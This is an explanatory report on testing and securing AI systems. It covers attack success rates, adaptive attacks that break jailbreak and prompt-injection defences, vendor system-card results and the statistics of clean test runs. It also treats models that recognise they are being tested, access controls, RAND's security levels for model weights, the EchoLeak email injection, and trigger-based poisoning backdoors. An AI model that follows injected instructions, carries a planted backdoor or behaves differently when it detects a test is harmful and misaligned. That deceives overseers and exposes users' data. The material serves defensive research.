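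Finding the worst input is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error, whereas a simple program could break image classifiers' defences far more effectively than any person.

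### Deciding what counts as a failure

A classifier that labels a cat as a lorry is clearly wrong, but the developer of a language model has to write a policy on what the model must not do before testers can identify a failure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's internal red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The paper reports that judging harmful content takes a detailed policy covering a wide range of situations, because people disagree about what is harmful. Ordinary security flaws are usually much easier to reproduce and rate.

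*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as something researchers can't observe directly, and attack success as one way of measuring it. A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal will report a different success rate from one who counts only answers that would help a criminal, even with the same model and prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, warns against comparing success rates without checking that they measure the same thing.

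Failures are often easier to recognise in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to send emails or make purchases. A program can check whether money left an account. The developer still has to decide which actions to forbid, because forwarding a contract to an outside address may be a serious leak at one company and routine at another.

### Testing by hand

Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the harm a product could do and then work out how an attacker could cause it. A model that is fairly harmless as a writing aid is much riskier when it summarises patients' records, so the two products need different tests.

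The team attacks whole products as well as models. In one operation, a model that accepts text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the requests were in an image. In another, the team found an outdated video component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, a weakness that prompting the model would not have revealed.

The team also plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. A test that covers only attackers would miss harmful output that reaches people who weren't trying to get it, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think is probably worse than harmful output that someone sought.

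### Automated attacks and benchmarks

Human testers are expensive, so developers also automate attacks. A program, often another language model, proposes an attack, sends it to the target, scores the response, and uses the score to improve its next proposal. Nasr and colleagues did this in two main ways. In one, they trained the attacking model to produce more of the attacks that scored well. In the other, they kept the best attacks and had a language model vary them.

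Automation also lets testers repeat the same attack many times. A language model can respond differently to identical prompts, so one refusal doesn't show that it will refuse again.

A benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that testers run against every model. It's easy to run and lets testers compare models, but it contains only known attacks. Developers can also train their models on it, on purpose or by accident. Nasr and colleagues report that defences that stop nearly all the attacks in public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new ones.

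### One competition, three success rates

Studies define the attack success rate differently, as *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes. Even within one study, the choice of what to count can change the result greatly.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, competing for $171,800 in prizes. In 44 simulated scenarios, each with its own rules for the agent, participants tried to make the agents break these rules, for example by leaking private data or carrying out forbidden transactions. They saw the agent's response immediately and could use it to refine their attacks.

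Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The published success rate is 12.7 per cent because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, which could each include several attempts. The organisers also report a rate of 100 per cent, because participants got every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour they targeted. A company worried about casual mischief might look at the 3.4 per cent figure, but the 100 per cent figure is more relevant if a single leak would ruin the company.

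Indirect attacks, hidden in third-party material, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's results for a later model. An organisation that tests only the chat window is therefore likely to miss its agent's greater vulnerability to indirect attacks.

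Using a more capable model did not reliably protect against attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it wasn't proportionally harder to attack.

An AI system graded the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts. They had reason to appeal when the grader wrongly rejected an attack but not when it wrongly accepted one, so the number of successes may be somewhat too high. The organisers used a stricter AI grader when they later selected 4,700 of the attacks for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark.

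### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attack that seemed most promising against each defence and adapted it. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

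They broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time:

- Two defences gave the model extra reminders of its real task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, and the adapted attack more than 95 per cent.
- The developers of another defence had trained a model to resist known attacks and reported a 2 per cent success rate. The adapted attack reached 96 per cent.
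- Four defences used a separate filter to detect attacks. The adapted attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the other.
- One defence relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. The attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the check, and 95 per cent with full knowledge of it.

On a selection of these defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Developers had good reason to expect this, because Tramèr and colleagues had similar success against defences for image classifiers in 2020.

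The researchers set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, and in the tests against filters, the attacking program had access to the filter's confidence scores. Criminals may have neither advantage, so the 95 per cent rate does not predict how often attacks on a product in use will succeed. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the results show that the original near-zero rates were mostly due to weak attacks.

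### Results from developers in 2026

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests of attacks hidden in material an agent reads. The table shows the results when the model reasons at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken | Opus 5 with extra safeguards, scenarios broken |
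|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large in every setting. In the coding tests, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeeded, but the attacker eventually succeeded in about a third of the scenarios, so readers need more than one figure.

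Anthropic describes these tests as adaptive, meaning that the attacker learns from the model's responses. In the coding test, however, the attacking program had learned from earlier models before the testers used it on Opus 5. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better. In the computer-use test, the program did practise directly on the test cases.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a benchmark of indirect attacks that Gray Swan collected in further competitions. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5 per cent of the time against the best model from another company. The comparison is slightly unfair to at least Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so participants had tuned some of them to beat it. Anthropic says Gemini's result isn't directly comparable.

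OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts on a larger version of the benchmark, down from 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result includes safeguards, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without any. The two companies also used different sets of attacks, so these figures don't show which model is more robust.

### What a clean result proves

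Suppose testers attack a system *n* times and never succeed. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

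If 300 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because the 95 per cent upper bound is 3/300. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

One per cent sounds low, but an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.01 and 500 attempts, it is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

An attacker with 500 tries would almost certainly get in, even though the testers had a perfect result. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* therefore calls a 1 per cent success rate against an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk.

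An organisation can use the same formulas to plan a test. If it wants to keep the chance of a break-in within 500 attempts below 5 per cent, *p* has to be below about 0.0001. To support that claim, it needs roughly 29,000 test attempts without a break-in, or 58 for every attempt it expects from the attacker, and few organisations could run that many by hand.

In Anthropic's web browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios when the extra safeguards were on. The Decoder reported the result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But with no failures in 129 scenarios, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/129, or 2.3 per cent. If the scenarios were a random sample of what users do, up to one in 43 situations might therefore fall to an attacker with ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts would make the bound ten times lower,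 but ten attempts on the same scenario are hardly independent. Anthropic also selected the scenarios by hand, so the figure may not apply to other situations at all.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas can give figures that are too high or too low. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38 and 99 per cent.

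A likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If half of them were completely safe and each attempt on the other half succeeded 9.4 per cent of the time, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7 per cent. The success rate would be about 31 per cent after ten attempts, and it could never exceed 50 per cent because no number of attempts would succeed in the safe half.

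The low average success rate is little comfort if the attacker can choose the target. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded (0.54 per cent), all in a single scenario, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 30 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 15 per cent at the average rate.

Testers' attempts may also be too similar. If they send 300 versions of one attack and the model resists them all, they have learned little about how it handles other attacks. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* describes the opposite error, in which many copies of one successful attack raise the success rate and make the system look weaker than it is. A good report therefore states how many different kinds of attack the testers tried.

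The biggest problem is that attackers can learn, and the 3/*n* bound applies only to attackers who behave like the testers. If testers made 3,000 attempts with an old list of attacks and none succeeded, the bound would be 0.1 per cent. An adapted attack might still succeed nearly every time, as happened to several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. More attempts of the same kind would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to attackers who adapt.

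Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair argument about someone who targets one company, but it is weaker when an attacker hides instructions on a public web page, because every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt.

### Errors in grading

A test with thousands of attempts needs an automatic grader, which is usually another language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these graders work well for simple tasks, like recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because an attacking program may learn to fool the grader with responses that only look like successes.

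A test that records no successful attacks is weaker evidence of security if the grader misses some successes. If the grader detects only a share *s* of the real successes in *n* attempts, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *s*). With 300 attempts and a grader that catches half the successes, the true rate could be as high as 2 per cent instead of 1.

False alarms matter more when successes are rare. A grader that wrongly marks 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes will report about ten successes in 1,000 attempts on a system that resisted them all. People can easily check ten cases, and they should do so before publishing the figure. Missed successes are harder to find because they would be among the other 990 attempts, and testers can only estimate their number by checking a sample.

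### How test results age

In spring 2025, most agents broke nearly all of the rules in the ART benchmark within 10 to 100 attempts. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum, so the results could no longer be used to compare them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for the same reason.

A high score on an old benchmark can mean that models have improved or that they have become familiar with its attacks. OpenAI tries to distinguish the two with a fixed set of jailbreaks, in which half the prompts come from an attacking program that it didn't use in training. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, including in the computer-use test, where the attacker practised on the test cases. This suggests that some of the progress is real.

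Test results can become outdated while a model is still on the market, as those for GPT-5.6 Sol show. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time, based on 1,130 attacks. In September, OpenAI reported 27.0 per cent, based on 1,810 attacks, including some from a later competition. The two companies may have tested it under different conditions, but one would expect the rate to rise as attackers keep learning.

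Changing the model can matter even more. Without extra safeguards, attacks in the web browser succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against its Claude Sonnet 5. A company that switched between these models would have to start its testing again, even though both come from the same developer.

A model's test results may not hold when a company gives it a new job. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. A test report is of limited use unless it includes the model version, setting, safeguards and date.

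### Testers who work for the developer

Developers usually choose who tests their models, what is tested and which results to publish. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* contrasts Anthropic's results for several settings with OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which covered prompt injection in only one setting, using known attacks. Customers who used the model in other ways learned little from OpenAI's figures, even if those figures were accurate.

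Outside testers help, though they often depend on the developer too. Gray Swan works with OpenAI and Anthropic, and several developers sponsored its 2025 competition. The competition was better protected against bias than most tests, because government institutes in the UK and the US coordinated the judging and almost 2,000 participants had a financial reason to find failures. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find successful attacks on its new models, but this programme wasn't ready for Opus 5 when the company published the model's system card.

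### Models that can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if its input suggests that it is being tested. For example, a simulated bank with three customers and obviously invented names could make a model more cautious than it would be at a real bank, and the measured attack success rate would then be too low.

OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested among the limitations of its results on whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions. It also warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Anthropic found that Opus 5 said less often than three other recent models that it suspected it was being tested, and doesn't know why. But when Anthropic analyzed the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader without saying so. Testers therefore can't rule out such awareness by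 reading what a model writes.

They can reduce it by making the test environment as similar as possible to the real one. The safest way to do this is to test a copy of the actual product with realistic but invented data, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

### Why test at all?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. The criticism is justified when an organisation says only that it has red-teamed its system. It would also apply to a company that did the adversarial testing Article 55 of the AI Act requires of the largest models, but used only well-known attacks.

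Although a clean test result is only weak evidence of security, a single verified successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can then try to fix it. Microsoft's team found the outdated video component this way, and the product's developers updated it and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used repeated rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. They recommend repeating the process because a repair can introduce new weaknesses.

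Testing is also the only direct evidence of how a system behaves under attack, because a list of safeguards shows only what the developer intended. Anthropic had to attack Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 to learn that one was far more resistant than the other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than it brings in, so a system does not have to be impossible to break. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1,000 dollars and each attempt costs 2 dollars. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which cost 200 dollars and leave a profit of 800 dollars. If the developer reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent, the average cost rises to 2,000 dollars and the attack loses money. It becomes profitable again if the attacker can automate attempts for a fraction of a cent each, so the developer also has to know how many attempts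 the system allows and what each one costs.

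## Which attacks do perimeter controls and authentication stop, and which do they miss?

Perimeter controls and authentication are good at stopping unauthorized users. They are much less effective against malicious content that arrives by a permitted route, such as a customer's question, an email or a training example. How well they protect an AI system therefore depends on whether its likely attackers need unauthorized access.

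### The controls, in the order a request meets them

Suppose a hospital runs a model that reads scans doctors at other clinics send over the internet. Each request first reaches a gateway, the only hospital machine that outsiders can contact directly. The gateway can reject requests that are too large, in the wrong format or from a blocked address. Behind it, network segmentation divides the hospital's computers into zones and allows only certain connections between them. The machine that runs the model can accept scans from the gateway but has no connection to the payroll system or the training data, so an intruder who takes over one machine still has to find a way into the next zone. Neither control stops a scan that someone has altered to hide a tumour, because it is still a valid image file.

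Doctors can authenticate with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a physical key. Programs and AI agents usually use cryptography instead. The sender signs each request with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate, signed by an authority the receiver trusts, links the key to an organisation. The receiver also checks that the certificate has not expired or been revoked.

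Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested signature and certificate checks in a simulation where AI agents from different organisations sent each other requests. With no defences, attacks by an outsider without credentials failed only 20 per cent of the time, because the model refused the request. When every request needed a signature, these attacks always failed. Attackers with a real key but a certificate from an untrusted issuer failed 56 per cent of the time when the system checked only signatures, and every time when it also checked certificates.

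Authorisation then determines what the sender may do. In a role-based system, a doctor may submit scans and read the results, while only certain engineers may replace the model. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. Checking only the initial request is not enough for an agent, because one request can lead it to take many actions. Nguyen and Husain therefore checked every attempt to read or change a database. One of their rules let agents read another organisation's records but not change them. With this rule, 71 per cent of attacks that attempted such changes failed, up from 16 per cent. Some still succeeded because the rule applied to only one of the agent's tools.

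Query limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given period. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker limited to ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Limits also slow attackers who need many answers to copy a model or refine an adversarial example.

The system also logs who sent what and when. If one clinic suddenly submits 50,000 scans overnight, a program can alert the hospital, and after an attack, investigators can find out which patients were affected. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that if an intruder edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. Nguyen and Husain's log stores only fingerprints of each action's details, which protects private data but also prevents investigators from reading a hostile instruction in the log.

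Training data and model weights need separate protection, since ordinary requests should never reach them directly. The hospital can encrypt them, restrict who may copy or change them, and check regularly that they are still the approved versions. In the simulation, an attacker who replaced the approved model still passed every identity check because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. Comparing the running model with the approved one caught every replacement.

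### What each control does against each attack

The table covers each control on its own. The attacker is assumed to have no account in the authentication row and to have one in every other row.

| Control | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction | Inversion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation and gateway | Unaffected: the altered input is still valid | Made harder: stored data are further from an intruder's reach | Unaffected: the queries are permitted | Unaffected: the queries are permitted | Unaffected: the text is permitted |
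| Authentication | Blocked, unless the input comes through something like a camera | Unaffected if the data come from public sources | Blocked: no account, no answers | Blocked: no account, no answers | Direct form blocked; indirect form unaffected |
| Authorisation by role | Unaffected: users may submit inputs | Made harder: fewer people can change the data | Made harder if ordinary users get less detailed answers | Made harder if ordinary users get less detailed answers | Unaffected, but the model can do less damage |
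| Query limits | Made harder: fewer trial inputs | Unaffected: the attacker needs to supply data, not get answers | Made harder: fewer answers to copy | Made harder: fewer answers to learn from | Direct form made harder; indirect form unaffected, because other people's requests deliver it |
| Logging | Made harder: repeated trials are visible | Made harder: changes to stored data are traceable | Made harder: a large volume of queries stands out | Made harder: unusual queries stand out | Made harder: operators can trace an attack and stop a repeat |
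| Protection of training data and weights | Made harder: the attacker can't use the parameters to calculate the alteration | Made harder for stored data; unaffected if someone altered the data at their source | Unaffected: the attacker needs only answers | Made harder: the attacker has to work from answers alone | Unaffected: the attacker needs only to supply text |

Authentication is the only control that blocks any of these attacks outright, and only if the attacker has no account. Logging makes an attack harder only if a person or program monitors the logs.

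### RAND's security levels for model weights

The most detailed public scheme for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). It defines five security levels for developers of the most advanced models, based on written sources and interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
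|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, a log of access |
| SL2 | Most professionals who look for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, query limits for each credential, two independent layers of security |
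| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights that are not in use by the live service, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for SL5.

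The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the hardware. Some considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely restrict legitimate use. The limits rely on model weights being much larger than written answers, since weights can take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out at most one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes about 12 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But a busy service may need a much higher limit, and at 100 megabytes per second the copy would take less than three hours.

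RAND's security levels are meant to prevent the theft and copying of model weights. They include some measures against hostile inputs, such as adversarial training at SL2, but RAND leaves the misuse of a model through its normal interface outside its scope. A developer could therefore guard its weights against foreign intelligence agencies and still sell a model that any customer can jailbreak. A high security level is good evidence that attackers won't get the model's files, but little evidence of how the model responds to hostile inputs.

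### The case for access controls

The best argument for these controls is that they reduce the number of possible attackers. If a hospital puts an AI scan reader on the open internet, anyone who finds it can attack it. Restricting access to 200 known users limits the attackers to those users and anyone who steals their passwords. Known users also risk losing access if they attack, because the hospital can trace an attack to an account and close it.

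Controls outside the model also give more predictable results than the model's resistance to attacks. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, one model resisted 93 per cent of prompt injections and two others resisted none. When a check outside the model fully covered an attack, such as one using an expired certificate, the result was the same for every model. Some permission restrictions also limit the damage when an attack on the model succeeds. If an email assistant has no access to payroll, an attacker who takes control of it can't make it send out the company's salary data.

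The checks can have little effect on performance. In the simulation, agents completed 92 per cent of their normal tasks with all the checks on and 91 per cent without them, and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

Nguyen and Husain report that the share of attacks that failed rose from 43 to 84 per cent overall. This figure depends on their choice of attacks, most of which were of the kind their checks are meant to stop. If half the attacks had been prompt injections, the improvement would have been much smaller. Most of the five models tested were also small or old, and four of them were on the panel of language models that judged the results. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how each check works than of how much safer a real company would become.

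Many attacks on AI systems also exploit ordinary weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack's impact can depend on the surrounding infrastructure as well as the model. IBM (2026) reported in a July press release that the two most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were badly configured cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces (the connections programs use to exchange data). Each accounted for 27 per cent of incidents, so together they account for between 27 and 54 per cent, depending on how much they overlap. Standard security work can prevent many of these breaches, but a company that spends its whole budget on adversarial training would remain exposed to them.

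Some less common incidents cost more than the most common ones, however. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of the same IBM study, lists average costs of $6.07 million for breaches involving model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.37 million for compromised applications, plug-ins and interfaces.

### How good are IBM's figures on missing controls?

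IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 97 per cent of organisations that had a security incident involving their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports a figure of 92 per cent for the following year.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out both studies. IBM sponsored and analysed them, and Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the kinds of identity and encryption products that the findings favour. The researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations for the 2025 report and 3,558 at 602 for the 2026 one. All of these organisations had recently suffered a data breach, so the studies don't show how common AI incidents are among companies generally.

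The 97 per cent applies only to the 13 per cent of organisations that reported an AI incident, so it means about 76 of 78 organisations. In 2026, 21 per cent reported one, so the 92 per cent means roughly 116 of 126.

IBM's press release made the first figure sound worse than it was. IBM (2025) wrote that 97 per cent reported "not having AI access controls in place", whereas the report says they lacked "proper" ones. A company that required passwords but no second proof of identity might lack proper controls but still have some. Hindsight probably affected the answers too, since few people would describe their controls as proper just after someone got past them. The press release also states that 60 per cent of the AI incidents led to compromised data. This seems to be the sum of two figures in the report, 31 per cent for unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29 per cent for loss of data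 integrity, although organisations could report both.

A figure of 97 per cent also means little unless one knows how many organisations without an AI incident lacked the same controls. If nearly all of them did, missing controls would explain nothing. The 2026 study allows a rough comparison, because 40 per cent of all its organisations, or about 241, reported using access controls on AI models and data. Only about 10 of the 126 with an AI breach had proper controls. If both questions measured the same thing, the other 231 were among the 476 organisations without an AI breach:

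231 / 476 ≈ 49 per cent, compared with 10 / 126 ≈ 8 per cent

This is a large difference, but the two questions probably measured slightly different things, because one asked about "proper" controls and the other about any controls. Companies that neglect access controls may also neglect other security measures. The figures are reasonable evidence that missing controls and AI breaches often occur together, but much weaker evidence that the controls would have prevented the breaches.

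IBM also acknowledges that its sample was not random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and that it probably favoured organisations with more mature security programmes. Each study used a different sample, so the fall from 97 to 92 per cent does not show that companies improved.

The classification of incidents is also doubtful. In the 2025 report, 24 per cent of the organisations with an AI incident said it involved model inversion. That seems high for an attack that takes some skill and is hard to notice. The interviewees included heads of finance and general managers, and some may have used the term for any data leak from an AI system.

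### Users with valid accounts

Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University warned that traditional security practices may not sufficiently address the risks of AI. For example, a login does not stop a hostile customer from submitting an altered image, trying to jailbreak a chatbot or copying a model through permitted queries.

The operator can check customers' identities before giving them accounts, limit their queries, return less detailed answers and close accounts with suspicious activity. These measures make an attack slower and riskier for the attacker. But an attacker can get around query limits by using several accounts.

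Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 answers to make a useful copy of the hospital's scan reader, and each account may send 1,000 scans a day. The attacker would need 100 days with one account but two days with 50. If the hospital lowered the limit to 100 scans a day, the attacker would need 20 days with 50 accounts, but a clinic that takes 300 scans a day could no longer use the service. Identity checks help by making it harder to open 50 accounts.

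Query limits do little against an attacker who has prepared an adversarial example on a substitute model, because a single submission may succeed and would leave nothing unusual in the log. The hospital has to test how often such inputs cause the model to make errors.

Attackers can also take over valid accounts, and IBM's 2025 report observes that many now log in this way instead of hacking in. Phishing-resistant authentication helps a great deal against stolen passwords, but it doesn't stop a customer who was hostile from the start.

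### Content that needs no login

Some systems have to accept material from people who never contact them directly. A car's camera records whatever is beside the road, including a sign with stickers on it, and an AI office assistant may read any email that reaches an employee's inbox. Authenticating the legitimate user doesn't stop an attacker from supplying this material, because the attacker doesn't need to log in.

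EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an outsider extract internal information by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked the assistant about something related, it could read the email and follow the instructions without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said no customers had been affected. The attacker needed an email address but no password, and the assistant used access that the employee's company had deliberately given it.

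Identity checks did little to stop prompt injection in Nguyen and Husain's simulation, where 51 per cent of injections failed without any defences and 52 per cent failed with all of them on. Nguyen and Husain did not design any of the checks to stop prompt injection, so stricter permissions might still help. But the result does show that a company can verify every agent's identity and remain about as exposed to these attacks.

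Least privilege is the most useful access control against these attacks. EchoLeak depended on an assistant that could read outsiders' emails, read internal files, and send information out. The leak would have failed if the assistant had lacked any one of these abilities. A company could, for example, let the assistant read outside emails only in sessions where it has no access to confidential files.

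This makes the assistant less useful, since employees may want it to compare a supplier's email with an internal contract. Under least privilege, an attacker can also still misuse anything the assistant is allowed to do. For example, an assistant that can't send anything could still give the employee a false summary of the supplier's offer.

The company could also accept material only from known senders. That would stop an email from a stranger, but not one from a supplier's hijacked account or a malicious document that a colleague forwards in good faith.

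### Data and models that arrive already tampered with

An organisation can guard its training data perfectly and still train on poisoned examples if someone tampered with them before collection. Many developers used to think large datasets gave them some protection, because an attacker who needed to control a fixed share of the data would have to poison far more documents for a large model than for a small one.

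Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

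The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, the poisoned share of the largest model's training data was:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

Earlier research assumed that attackers might control 0.1 per cent of the data, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. One person could write 250 web pages.

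Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a model to a task. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The result has limits, because the experiment tested a fairly harmless effect, gibberish, on models much smaller than some now in use. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that large datasets are safe because of their size.

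Provenance checks are the main access-side defense against poisoned data. The developer records where each document came from, accepts data only from approved sources, and compares files with fingerprints that their publishers provide. These checks work against someone who changes a file after its publisher releases it, but not if the publisher's copy was already poisoned. Data from the open web may have no publisher to vouch for it. In explaining its focus on weights, RAND similarly notes that training data often come from public sources or commercial suppliers and are less under the developer's control.

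The more poisoned documents a filter removes, the more an attacker has to plant. If it removes 99 per cent of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant about 25,000. A filter would probably detect random tokens quite easily, but documents that read like normal text would be harder to detect.

Downloaded models have the same problem. If a company approves a model that already contains a backdoor, comparing the running model with the approved one won't reveal it, because both contain it. The company has to test the model for backdoors before approving it, and those tests can miss some triggers.

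### Insiders

Employees and contractors already have credentials, and some can reach training data or weights that no customer could. They may also be able to switch off the controls. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company can therefore have strong passwords, encryption and outside reviews and still depend on the honesty of its staff.

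SL3 is the first security level meant to stop insiders. It reduces the number of people who can access the weights, has them work through software that makes copying difficult, and includes a programme for detecting insider threats. Sensitive actions may need approval from more than one person. These measures also help against outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unrealistic. Researchers need models to do their work, so every restriction on access makes them somewhat less productive. Software that lets researchers work on the weights without copying them reduces this conflict between security and productivity.

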